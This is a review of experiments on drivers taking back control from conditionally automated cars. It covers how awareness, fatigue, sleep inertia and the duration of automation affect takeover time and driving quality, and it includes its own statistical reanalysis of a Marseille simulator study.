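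Their own experiment gave drivers time to get ready. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while a hidden driver in the back seat steered their vehicle behind another car around a test track at 60 to 70 km/h. The takeover request came 5 to 7 seconds before the car in front moved aside to reveal a lane of cones laid out like roadworks, and 9 to 11 seconds before the vehicle reached the first cone.

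Nobody crashed, and drivers started steering slightly earlier after automation, on average 3.2 to 3.4 seconds before they would have reached the cones, compared with 3.0 seconds in manual driving. Their top speed was also slightly higher, at about 68 km/h instead of 65, and their peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high. The peak sideways acceleration averaged about 1.5 m/s², well below the roughly 4 m/s² that marks an evasive swerve. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers had slowed slightly while finding the accelerator and then hurried to catch up, which would produce these differences without any fault in calibration.

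The comparison makes automation look somewhat better than it should, because all the drivers had more experience with the cones by the time they met them after an automated period. They had already practised the cones and then driven through them manually. There was also no traffic, and speeds were low. The experiment differed from the simulator studies in setting and timing, and Pipkorn and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these reduced the aftereffects. They propose running the same protocol in a simulator and on a track to find out.

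### Awareness and spare capacity

Drivers who face the same hazard with the same warning still differ in how well they take over. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to explain these differences with situation awareness and spare capacity, which they define as a driver's capability minus the demands of the task. In a simulator in Delft, 57 people had 7 seconds to take over and change lanes round a collision. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, and analysed 466 takeovers. The car had driven itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before each takeover, so the experiment provides no evidence about long automated periods.

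The team first predicted each measure from the driver's age, experience and style. They then added awareness, spare capacity or both, and recorded how much the typical prediction error shrank.

| Measure predicted | Adding awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 10% smaller | No significant change |
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% smaller | No significant change |
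| Time to first deliberate input | 6% smaller | 12% smaller |
| Largest steering angle | No significant change | 10% smaller |
| Peak acceleration | No significant change | 14% smaller |
| Peak deceleration | No significant change | 13% smaller |
| Minimum time to collision | No significant change | No significant change |

Alert drivers who had kept an eye on the road were quick to look up and press the button, but this was a poor guide to how smoothly they then drove. Drivers with less spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more sharply. Minimum time to collision did not depend on alertness, watching the road or spare capacity. Its best predictors were age and the distance a person had driven over the years. Some inexperienced drivers seemed to score well on this measure because they took over abruptly.

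These are correlations, and some could run the other way. Participants rated their capability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover, so a driver who had just braked violently may have judged the task harder for that reason. People who checked their mirrors more often and for longer handled the car more abruptly, and Liang and colleagues interpreted the extra checking as a sign of low spare capacity. But heavier traffic could produce the same pattern, because it gives a driver more to check and less room to manoeuvre. Either way, the amount of mirror checking is a poor measure of how well a driver takes over. Drivers' own ratings are also a poor measure, since the people most satisfied with their performance tended to be risk-takers who had spent little time looking at their mirrors.

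### Is a fast takeover a good one?

It is reasonable to assume that drivers who respond earlier drive better once they have control, since they have more time to act. Mole and colleagues found support for this in several experiments, where drivers steered more smoothly in the situations where they responded earlier.

Takeover time is a poor guide to driving quality when urgency makes drivers respond faster. In the BMW simulator, the drivers with the least time responded first but drove no better. A short takeover time may therefore be a sign of a bad situation. Similar takeover times can also hide differences in driving quality. Mole and colleagues cite an experiment on non-urgent takeovers in which a distracting task barely changed how soon drivers looked at the road and put their hands on the wheel, but did change how they steered.

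A slow response does harm only if it delays something the driver needs to do. On the Gothenburg track, manual drivers began steering about 3 seconds before the first cone. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the cone, so a driver could wait 6 to 8 seconds before a late takeover would delay the steering. Drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch the automation off, so most had several seconds to spare. The 5-second condition in the BMW simulator left far less time. Manual drivers there acted about 1.2 seconds after the accident came into view (excluding one who moved before it was visible), and nobody can put down a tablet, look up and grasp the situation that quickly.

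Extra time helps drivers most when they know what is coming, as the Volvo employees did, because drivers who meet an unfamiliar hazard need part of that time to understand it. Still, one participant on the track let the 6 seconds allowed for switching off the automation run out and got through the cones without crashing.

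## What happens to a driver's awareness and alertness while the car drives?

How well a driver takes over depends partly on the driver's state beforehand. Drivers who have been reading, daydreaming or dozing are all out of the loop, but they need different amounts of time to recover. In *Fahrerspezifische Aspekte beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, a German report on driver state, Feldhütter, Hecht and Bengler separate alertness (how awake the driver is) from attention (what the driver's mind is on). A driver has to be alert to respond well, but an alert driver may still be attending to something else. The processes in the table all reduce readiness rather than skill. The first three affect attention and the last two affect alertness.

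| Process | Usual measure | Recovery after a takeover request |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | Eye tracking | About a second |
| Stale picture of the traffic | Questions while the simulation is frozen | From 3 seconds for lanes to 20 or more for speeds |
| Mind wandering | Questionnaires, tests with rare signals | Unclear |
| Fatigue from having too little to do | Observers' ratings, eyelid closure | Unclear, but it can outlast the automated drive |
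| Sleep | Brain waves | 15 seconds is too short, 60 probably enough |

### Where the out-of-the-loop finding came from

A 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris established the out-of-the-loop problem using a navigation task that did not involve steering a car. Participants had help from an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, until the researchers made it fail. Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

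Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to think through the information, while people who watch a program choose can see the same information without thinking about it. If the same is true of driving, a Level 2 driver may watch the road as instructed and still understand less of it than someone who is steering. Endsley and Kiris also listed lapses of vigilance, automation complacency, changed feedback and a possible loss of skill as causes of the wider problem.

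Their result suggested that designers should automate only part of a task, so that the person stays involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined these intermediate levels of automation. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the later evidence as sparse and somewhat mixed, so the advice is less well supported than the original finding.

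### Eyes off the road

Drivers steering by hand have to look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds, according to research cited in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014). Once the car steers itself, they can look elsewhere for as long as they like. In one simulator experiment the paper reviews, drivers looked at the road 72% of the time in manual driving and 53% when the car controlled both steering and speed. They had a DVD player on 2.6% of the time in manual driving and 32.5% with automation. On a test track, 10 of 12 people in an automated car reached into the back, and 6 wrote texts or emails.

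Researchers measure drivers' attention to the road with cameras that track their eyes. The simplest measure is the share of time spent looking at the road, but it doesn't show how long each glance away lasts. A driver who looks away ten times for one second each is in a better position than one who looks away once for ten seconds, although the total is the same. Average glance length can also hide long glances. Zeeb and colleagues cite work on manual driving in which a harder task produced more extremely long glances away from the road but barely changed the average.

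Even tired drivers usually look back at the road within about a second of a takeover request, and looking back is the fastest part of the recovery.

### Automation can also raise awareness

Automation frees attention that drivers can use to watch the road. De Winter and colleagues compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, where the driver still steers, and with automation that controls both steering and speed. Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 out of 100 in manual driving, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 with the fuller automation. In 12 studies that gave drivers a task on an in-car screen, drivers completed 2.6 times as many items with the fuller automation as in manual driving.

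Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking about the surrounding traffic. Drivers using adaptive cruise control scored 83% in one such experiment and 77% in another, compared with 68% and 52% for manual drivers. The favourable evidence for automation that also steers comes from military vehicles in convoy. In one experiment, 12 people looking for barrels, cones and rubbish bins by the road found 47% of them when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove.

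The result reverses when drivers are doing other visual tasks. In a simulator experiment with 12 people doing such tasks, drivers noticed sheep and police cars at the roadside 63% of the time under automation and 77% in manual driving. De Winter and colleagues conclude that automation can improve awareness if drivers have a reason or an instruction to watch the surroundings, but reduces it if they turn to other tasks.

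The finding that automation can improve awareness applies to few ordinary drives. The people in the convoy were told to look for objects, which most drivers are not, and finding a barrel is easier than predicting what another driver will do. Still, the review refutes the idea that automation inevitably makes drivers less aware, since the effect depends on how they use the attention it frees.

### How long it takes to rebuild a picture of the traffic

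A driver who looks down remembers where the other cars were, but that memory soon goes out of date. A car travelling 10 km/h faster gains more than 50 metres in 20 seconds, so it may move from the mirror to the blind spot while the driver is reading a message.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured how quickly people can build such a picture from nothing. In the study, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat and with the mirrors visible. Each clip contained four or six other cars and lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, equally fast or faster.

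Participants needed different amounts of time to judge different parts of the traffic scene. They were better at placing cars in the correct lane after a 3-second clip than after a 1-second clip, but longer clips didn't help further. The number of cars they placed became more accurate with clips of up to about 7 seconds, and the cars' positions with clips of up to about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. To check that some clips weren't simply easier, the researchers gave two groups clips that started at different moments but ended at the same one. The group with the longer clip judged speeds better in 23 of 24 cases.

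Eye tracking may explain why people work out the cars' speeds last. Between the second and fourth seconds, people divided their time about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked mostly ahead and checked the mirrors less often. Lu and colleagues think people first locate the cars, then watch individual cars long enough to see how they are moving.

The 20-second figure is partly due to the cars' similar speeds. The participants' car travelled at 28 metres a second (about 100 km/h), and the others were at most 2.5 metres a second faster or slower. A car that was 1.25 metres a second faster gained only about 9 metres in 7 seconds, which is hard to see in a mirror. People most need to notice cars that are closing fast, and they would presumably notice one closing at 40 km/h much sooner.

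Other features of the experiment made the task easier than a real takeover. The participants were young people at an engineering university, where spatial skills tend to be above average. They were awake and knew they would be questioned, and the cars never braked or changed lanes. Lu and colleagues therefore say they may have underestimated the time drivers need. They also cite a simulator study in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to detect a possible hidden pedestrian as reliably as people who had been driving all along.

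After the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, drivers who started out knowing nothing about the surrounding traffic would probably know which lanes the nearby cars were in, but little about how those cars were moving. That may be enough for braking in a straight line, but it is a poor basis for changing lanes. Drivers who have glanced up regularly already know more about the traffic when they start to take over.

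People also seem to be poor judges of their own awareness. Participants who said they had enough time did not reconstruct the traffic significantly better than those who said they did not. Drivers told to take over "when you feel ready", as in the Department for Transport experiment, have to rely on this judgement.

### Mind wandering

Drivers can also lose track of the traffic while looking at it. When nothing happens for a long time, their minds wander and they take in less of what they see. This can happen even to a Level 2 driver who is following every instruction. Feldhütter and colleagues describe mind-wandering as a way of coping with monotony, like picking up a phone.

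Mind wandering is harder to measure than looking away, because an eye tracker still records the driver's gaze as on the road. Indirect signs include a narrower spread of gaze and fewer checks of the side mirrors. Researchers can also play rare sounds and time the driver's response, or use a questionnaire after the drive to ask what the driver was thinking about. However, the sounds give the driver something to listen for, which may itself reduce mind wandering, and questionnaires depend on drivers remembering when their attention drifted.

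It is unclear how quickly drivers recover from daydreaming. A loud takeover request presumably interrupts a daydream at once, but the driver still has to work out what they missed. If the automation fails without warning, the driver keeps daydreaming until the hazard gets their attention.

### Fatigue from having too little to do

Feldhütter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fatigue. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep or from driving when the body is normally asleep. Active fatigue comes from too much work, such as an hour in heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monotony and having too little to do, so it is the kind automation is most likely to cause.

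A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the share of a minute during which the driver's eyes are at least 80% closed. Drivers can also rate their own sleepiness, usually on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or trained observers can rate it from video. Speed and lane-keeping can reveal a tired driver in an ordinary car, but not while the automation is driving.

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, compared automated and manual driving in a simulator with 60 people. Half had slept normally, for just under 8 hours on average, and half had slept just under 5. Within each half, 15 people drove manually and 15 used Level 3 automation. Participants had no phones and nothing else to do. Every five minutes, observers watched a minute of infrared video and rated tiredness from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired), using signs such as yawning and slow blinks.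 Participants did not know about the ratings, so they had no reason to fake tiredness to end the drive early.

UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, a report on the same experiment from the German insurers' accident research body, gives the time by which half the drivers in each group had become moderately tired:

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Short of sleep | About 20 minutes | About 40 minutes |
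| Rested | About 35 minutes | Few signs of tiredness after an hour |

Rested drivers in the automated car tired slightly sooner than manual drivers who were short of sleep, and some people using the automation fell asleep. The comparison between automated and manual driving is fairly well controlled, but the rested and tired drivers differed in more than sleep. The rested drivers drove in the daytime, while those short of sleep drove late in the evening through a simulated night.

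The drive ended with heavy rain and a takeover request, and 5 seconds later the car in front braked hard. Rested drivers switched the automation off after 2.4 seconds on average. About 30% of the drivers who were short of sleep were slower, with an average of 3.2 seconds and a much wider spread. UDV also reports that 90% of tired drivers had looked at the road after 1 second, had their hands and feet in place after 3 to 4 seconds, and had switched the automation off after 6 to 7 seconds. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of them to look at the mirror and the speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than manual drivers took.

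UDV treats those two glances as signs that the driver has understood the situation, and recommends a warning of 12 to 15 seconds. These signs are imperfect because a driver with a braking car ahead has good reason to check the speedometer later. Tired drivers dealt with the braking car about as well as manual drivers did, although Vogelpohl and colleagues found that people who had used automation were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake. UDV's advice to limit automated drives to 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do is therefore based much more on how tired people looked than on how badly they drove.

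Automation may reveal tiredness as well as cause it. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* tested people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier with the automation than when they drove manually, and they drifted into sleep more often. The researchers think many people are short of sleep without noticing, and that driving keeps them active enough to hide it. Participants also reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention both during the automated drive and after it, which suggests that taking the wheel does not immediately relieve this kind of fatigue.

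The effect seems to be smaller on real roads when the driver has to supervise. In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, 89 people drove on a Swedish motorway, some manually and some with Level 2 automation. Driving at night after too little sleep made them much sleepier, while the automation made only a slight difference. Real traffic is more stimulating than a simulated motorway, and Level 2 drivers still have to monitor the road, so the result does not rule out a larger effect at Level 3.

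### Falling asleep, and waking up to drive

Drivers sometimes fall asleep even when they know it is unsafe. In a test-track experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, eight of 30 people fell asleep although researchers had told them that the automation might suddenly steer wrongly and that they would have to intervene.

A sleeping driver is unaware of the road, and waking up does not immediately restore full mental function. The groggy period after waking is called sleep inertia. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) used electrodes on the scalp to confirm that participants were asleep before the takeover request. The electrodes record the brain's electrical activity, which shows how deep the sleep is. Once awake, these drivers made errors while taking over and drove worse afterwards.

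*Resync* (2021), a paper on ways of waking passengers, summarizes two studies by Wörle and colleagues. Sleep slowed drivers' reactions by about 3 seconds. A 60-second warning seemed to be enough, but drivers who had only 15 seconds drove significantly worse. The minimum for Automated Lane Keeping Systems is even shorter, at ten seconds, so a driver who has dozed off in such a car could struggle to take over safely even if the request wakes them.

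In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied the first minutes after waking. Twenty-four people came to a simulator in the evening after sleeping about four hours the night before. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep in a reclining seat before a request to take over within 30 seconds. For comparison, they also did a five-minute drive with a podcast to keep them awake. In 47 cases, they were asleep when the request came, mostly in stage N2, which is deeper than the first light stage (N1) but not the deepest.

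After waking from N2 or deeper sleep, drivers showed almost twice as much slow brain activity during the takeover as drivers who had already been awake. It was still about a third higher in the first 30 seconds of manual driving, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the next 30. Their hearts beat 9.5 times a minute faster than those of awake drivers just after the takeover, and the average stayed higher for about four minutes. Tomzig and colleagues call this combination a paradox because a fast heartbeat normally goes with being alert. They suspect it reflects the stress of having to drive while groggy. A monitoring system that relied on heart rate alone could therefore classify a groggy driver as alert.

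The average takeover time of 16.4 seconds doesn't measure sleep inertia, because some drivers were already awake and everyone had to wake or reorient themselves in a seat that was moving upright. An earlier analysis of the same drives found that how long people had been allowed to nap made little difference, while the stage of sleep just before the request mattered more. Drivers made more errors after N2 or deeper sleep, but their takeover times were clearly longer only after light sleep. The differences between stages remain uncertain because there were only 10 awakenings from light sleep and 3 from the deepest stage, but a quick response from someone who has just woken up clearly doesn't guarantee good driving.

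Aviation guidelines are more cautious and advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. Tomzig and colleagues describe an Air Canada flight in 2011 on which the first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. The incident that followed injured seven passengers, and the report on it named sleep inertia as the main cause. A pilot who has just woken can leave a colleague in control for a while, but a driver alone in a car cannot.

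### Awake but not watching

An interesting task can keep a driver awake by providing new things to notice and decide, which the automated drive lacks. But a game or a film also occupies the eyes and mind, which the driver needs to keep track of traffic. After half an hour, the driver may be wide awake but not know whether there is a car in the next lane. Forbidding the task would not necessarily help, because a bored driver may also stop watching the traffic, and then fall asleep.

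De Winter and colleagues suggest in their review that automation speeds up responses when it frees a busy driver's attention, and slows them when it leaves the driver drowsy. In one experiment they reviewed, people responded to arrows on the simulator screen in 1.35 seconds under automation and 1.97 seconds in manual driving. In another, people responded to a red lamp in 1.73 seconds under automation and 1.06 seconds in manual driving. Many in the second experiment complained of drowsiness, although each automated session lasted only about 10 minutes.

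UDV reports that in the German experiments, tired drivers with nothing to do took about as long to take over as alert drivers who had been absorbed in a demanding task, though the tired drivers looked up sooner. Tired drivers probably do worse after taking over, because they are still tired, whereas a driver absorbed in a game can put it down.

Both UDV and Vogelpohl and colleagues therefore suggest giving drivers a task that the car controls and can stop when the driver must take over. This would bring the driver's eyes back to the road quickly, but the driver would still have to work out what the traffic is doing. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* leaves open whether interesting tasks do more to keep drivers alert or to distract them. Listening may be a reasonable compromise, since it leaves the eyes free and Zhang and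 colleagues found no significant effect of auditory tasks on takeover time. However, a driver absorbed in a podcast can look at the road for a long time without following the traffic.

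## Does a longer automated period make the takeover worse?

Drivers who have nothing to do look tired after about half an hour of automation, so they might take over worse after an hour than after five minutes. Few researchers have tested this. Most keep the automated period short for practical reasons, as Portron, Perrotte and colleagues note in *Getting back in the loop* (2024). An hour-long drive yields one takeover and takes as much simulator time as a dozen short drives.

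The few experiments that varied the duration of automation tested drivers' readiness to take over rather than their skill. All of them used takeover requests, so they don't show how duration affects a driver who has to notice a failure without a warning.

### Comparisons within the first half hour

In a 2017 simulator experiment in Munich, drivers took over after 5 or 20 minutes of automation, with about 6 seconds' notice. Average takeover time differed by only 0.1 seconds, according to Pipkorn and colleagues. Drivers' gaze behaviour changed over the 20 minutes, but their accelerations and time to collision did not differ significantly from those of drivers who took over after 5 minutes.

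Pipkorn and colleagues found a larger difference on their own test track, though much of it came from drivers' trouble with the buttons that switched the automation off. The 17 Volvo employees who steered through the cones did so after 4.5 minutes of automation and again after 14, and about half of them had the longer period first. They took an average of 2.91 seconds to switch the automation off after the short period and 3.53 seconds after the long one. They had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. Four drivers let go too soon after the long period and had to try again, while nobody did this after the short period.

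Without those four drivers, the average after 14 minutes falls to 3.12 seconds, which removes about two thirds of the delay. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers had forgotten the instruction, or were so absorbed in their game that they clicked the buttons as they would in an ordinary car. Three of the four had the long period last, when more time had passed since they practised, which fits the first explanation. But there were only four mistakes, and if drivers were equally likely to make one after either period, all four would still come after the same period one time in eight.

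Once drivers had taken back control, the length of the automated period made little difference to how they drove. Top speeds were almost identical after the long and short periods. Peak sideways acceleration averaged 1.57 m/s² after the long period and 1.47 m/s² after the short one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pipkorn (2020) includes the same experiment in the thesis *The automation effect* and limits the conclusion to automated periods of less than 15 minutes.

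Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared 5 minutes of automation with 30 and gave drivers no other task, expecting them to become drowsy. Of the 57 participants in a static simulator, some drove manually and the rest used automation, either in traffic or on an empty road. They encountered a crash site, a construction site and a motorway junction. The situation strongly influenced how well they took over, but Radlmayr detected no effect from changes in the drivers' state over the drive.

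Radlmayr also combined these data with a second experiment and found that takeover time and braking depended heavily on the individual driver. This makes it harder to compare 5 minutes of automation in one group with 30 minutes in another, because if the groups are small, a few habitually slow drivers can produce a difference or hide one.

### An hour of automation

Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019), in *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, avoided that problem by testing the same 30 people after periods of different lengths. Each person watched a film of their choice in a moving simulator and took over after 10 minutes, then after an hour, then after another 10 minutes. After the hour, drivers were drowsier, responded later and swerved more sharply. Portron and colleagues give the delay as 0.5 seconds, about the same as on the test track, although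 the difference in length between the short and long periods was five times as large.

Everyone went through the automated periods in the same order, so practice complicates the comparison. Practice would tend to make the second takeover faster than the first, so the hour of automation may have slowed drivers by more than the half-second measured. Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short automated periods instead of one long one, and the third takeover is relevant because it followed a short period that brought the total automated time to 80 minutes. But drivers had already dealt with two requests by then, which would also have helped them, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of that practice from the benefit of a short period.

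Jarosch and Bengler (2019), in *Is It the Duration of the Ride or the Non-driving Related Task?*, compared takeovers from two studies in a BMW simulator that differed only in how long the car had driven itself. Three trained raters judged the takeovers from video. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the automated periods were 25 and 50 minutes, and more drivers crashed or lost control after the longer one. Jarosch and Bengler concluded that duration seemed to matter more than what the driver had been doing, but they also found that performance varied greatly between drivers and that the situations could cause problems for most of them.

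The experiments that found worse driving were therefore the ones with the longest automated periods. Pipkorn and colleagues considered whether urgency could explain this instead. It probably can't, because the experiments where duration mattered didn't consistently give drivers less time to take over. Drivers had roughly 10 seconds in Bourrelly's experiment and 7 in the BMW simulator, where duration mattered, compared with 9 to 11 seconds on the test track and 6 in Munich, where it hardly did.

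If the effect of duration is real, it could build up steadily or appear only after some threshold. Comparing only two durations cannot show which, because any two points lie on a straight line.

### Four durations in one experiment

Portron and colleagues divided 51 students at Aix-Marseille University, with an average age of 22, into four groups that had 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automation. They matched the groups as well as they could on age, sex, annual mileage and a questionnaire about how readily people doze off.

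The students first practised two urgent takeovers, with 4.95 and 3 seconds to respond, and nobody crashed. Then they drove on a simulated motorway for two minutes, switched on the automation and watched the film *Aquaman* on a screen beside the steering wheel. They knew that a takeover request would come but not when, and they had no clock.

When the request came, the car in front started to brake from 113 to 33 km/h. A driver who did nothing would hit it 8.3 seconds later. The simulated car had no emergency braking, since that would have made it hard to tell a good takeover from a failed one. Drivers had to avoid the car in front by changing lanes, with or without braking first, and the researchers removed all other traffic to keep the next lane free. After a 10-minute break, everyone repeated the drive, with the film continuing from where it had stopped.

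| | 5 min | 15 min | 45 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time, first drive | 3.21 s | 3.47 s | 4.07 s | 4.51 s |
| Mean takeover time, second drive | 3.27 s | 3.52 s | 3.67 s | 4.18 s |
| Crashes, first drive | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Crashes, second drive | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Drivers who crashed | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 12 |

In the first drive, takeover time rose with each increase in the length of the automated period. Drivers in all four groups looked up at the road after about a second. Most of the increase came between that first glance and the first input, an interval that grew from 2.24 seconds in the 5-minute group to 3.27 seconds in the 60-minute group.

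Portron and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover time among the four groups (p = 0.097). They then pooled the groups into those below and above 30 minutes, which averaged 3.35 and 4.33 seconds, a significant difference (p = 0.019). Because they chose this comparison after seeing the upward trend, the second p-value is less convincing than if they had planned it.

However, their first test was also a poor match for their hypothesis, because it checked for any difference between the groups and ignored their order, while the researchers had predicted a steady rise. A straight line fitted to the four published means, taking account of the spread and number of drivers in each group, rises by about 0.23 seconds for every extra 10 minutes of automation (p ≈ 0.01). This calculation relies on the times being roughly normally distributed, but it doesn't depend on where the researchers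 split the groups. On the second drive, the rise is 0.14 seconds per 10 minutes (p ≈ 0.2). So there is fairly good evidence that duration slowed the first takeover in this experiment, but little evidence that it slowed the second.

These averages leave out everyone who crashed, including three of the 13 drivers in the 45-minute group on the first drive.

How well people drove after taking over had no clear relation to how long the automation had lasted. Only two related measures differed significantly, and only in the first drive. Drivers in the 5-minute group took 8.1 seconds to return to their lane after swerving out of it, while those in the 15-minute group took 4.4 seconds and covered about half the distance. If long automation made drivers clumsier, the difference should have been between the short groups and the long ones, rather than between these two.

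### Counting the crashes

Drowsiness increased with the length of the drive, but crashes did not. A rater watched video of each driver and scored drowsiness from 0 to 4 for every minute of the drive. The average peak score was higher in the groups with longer drives. This is partly because a longer drive gives more chances to record a high score, but the ratings also rose during the 45- and 60-minute drives.

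Portron and colleagues report the percentage of each group that crashed in each drive. Nobody crashed twice, so adding the counts from the two drives gives the number of drivers who crashed. That total is 0 of 13 in the 15-minute group and 7 of 13 in the 45-minute group, which looks like a dramatic difference.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of that result if duration made no difference. Seven of the 26 drivers in the two groups crashed, and there are 657,800 ways to choose seven people from 26. In 1,716 of them, all seven come from the 45-minute group, so the probability is 1,716 / 657,800, or about 0.0026. Doubling it to allow for an equally extreme result in the opposite direction gives a p-value of about 0.005.

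But nobody predicted that 15 minutes would be safe and 45 dangerous. Four groups make six pairs, and the 15- and 45-minute pair stands out because it is the most extreme. A cautious correction is to multiply its p-value by six, which gives 0.03. None of the other five pairs has a p-value below 0.09 even before correction. If duration is what matters, the 5- and 60-minute groups should differ most, but they barely differ (4 of 13 and 3 of 12).

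If the crashes are pooled the way the researchers pooled the takeover times, 4 of 26 drivers crashed after the shorter periods and 10 of 25 after the longer ones, with a p-value of about 0.06. This may hint at a real effect, but the difference comes entirely from the two middle groups. The absence of crashes in a group of 13 people is also weak evidence of safety, because it is compatible with a true crash rate of about one in five.

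Video of the last minute before each crash suggests a reason for the irregular pattern. Portron and colleagues attribute only two of the 14 crashes to extreme drowsiness, one after 45 minutes and one after 5. The other drivers were absorbed in the film and failed to notice the request or react to it. In most cases, then, the driver crashed without starting to take over, rather than after a slow takeover.

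The film is a further complication because everyone in a group was at the same point in it when the request came. The 15-minute group was watching a fight on both drives and had no crashes. The 45-minute group was watching an important conversation on the first drive and a fight on the second, and had crashes on both, including four after the fight. This makes it hard to attribute the crashes to the type of scene, but the experiment still can't separate the effect of 45 minutes in the car from the effect of what was on screen when the request came.

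### What drivers learned from the first request

Drivers who avoided the crash handled the second drive more smoothly. On average, their hardest braking fell from 7.6 to 5.4 m/s², and they reached the furthest point of their swerve after 7 seconds instead of 11. Some had braked hard and then hesitated behind the slow car on the first drive, but more of them braked lightly and changed lanes immediately on the second. The groups also became more alike, and the drivers with more than 30 minutes of automation cut the time between looking up and acting from 3.04 to 2.48 seconds.

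Yet there were eight crashes on the second drive and six on the first. None of the six drivers who crashed on the first drive crashed on the second. With so few crashes, this could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that they learned from crashing. If the eight later crashes had been distributed at random among the drivers, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that none involved those six.

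Experience seems to have helped the drivers who responded to the takeover request, but not to have made it more likely that everyone would respond. It also makes the effect of duration hard to measure, because drivers already knew what the emergency looked like by the second drive. That drive doubles the data, but even the first came straight after two practice takeovers.

### Why duration is hard to isolate

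A longer drive gives tiredness more time to develop, but drivers tire at different rates. In *Drowsiness in conditional automation*, most participants reported a high level of drowsiness before 15 minutes had passed. People like them would be drowsy in both a 15-minute and a 45-minute drive, while others are still alert after an hour. The 5-minute group in Marseille was also the least prone to dozing, despite the matching, with an average of 6.5 on the questionnaire against 8.8 to 9.9 in the other groups. Some of the difference in takeover time may therefore have existed before the automation started.

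Drowsiness also comes and goes. In one German experiment with an hour of automation, researchers encouraged some people to get tired. A quarter of them showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep at some point, mostly between 20 and 40 minutes in. They took over no worse at the end than people who had been free to keep themselves busy, perhaps because the request came after their drowsiness had peaked. Portron and colleagues likewise found that drivers were often not at their sleepiest in the minute when they had to take over. An experiment with a single request at a fixed time tests each driver at only one moment, and if that moment is unrepresentative for three or four drivers, it can change the result for a group of 13.

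What the driver does during the drive can matter as much as its length. In another simulator experiment, 73 people all took over after 50 minutes, and those with a monotonous monitoring task did worse than those who had been answering quiz questions. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues found the research on demanding mental tasks inconsistent. People may also differ in how engaging they find the same activity, such as watching a particular film.

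Experimenters usually keep the task the same to isolate the effect of duration, but in ordinary use the task would change with the duration. Someone with five minutes of automation might glance at a message, while someone with an hour has time to read a magazine or look for something on the back seat. Jarosch and colleagues describe an on-road study with a hidden driver in which people took 5.1 seconds to take over if they had been turned round searching a bag behind them, and 3 to 3.6 seconds if their task had not required them to turn. If long periods encourage people to move further from the driving position, experiments in which everyone sits facing a screen will underestimate the harm.

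The experiments also stop at about an hour. A driver on a long motorway journey could use automation for several hours, with a few breaks, and do the same again the next day. None of the participants did this. The effect might keep growing, or level off once the driver's boredom stops increasing. Someone who has used the system every day for months may also trust it more than a student who first used it that afternoon and knew the researchers were planning something.

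### How large the effect seems to be

The best-supported conclusion is that drivers respond to a takeover request about half a second to a second more slowly after 45 minutes to an hour of automation than after 5 to 15 minutes. Two experiments with films support this, one of which tested the same drivers after both shorter and longer periods. For periods of less than half an hour, any effect is small and hard to detect. It is less clear whether people also drive worse after a longer period. The BMW comparison and the study by Bourrelly and colleagues suggest that they do, but the results from Marseille show no consistent pattern.

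Holding something causes a longer delay than this. Jarosch and colleagues report that, on real roads, people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, while people playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5 seconds.

An extra second still matters when time is short. If takeover times are log-normal, the pooled averages and spreads from Marseille imply that about 2% of drivers would need more than 7 seconds to take over after a shorter period of automation, and about 3% after a longer one. But drivers crashed in 14 of the 102 drives, usually because they had not reacted at all, so missed requests were a much bigger danger than slow responses. Drivers missed requests after both 5 minutes and an hour of automation. In a real car, emergency braking might have prevented some of these crashes, and real danger might have made people more careful.

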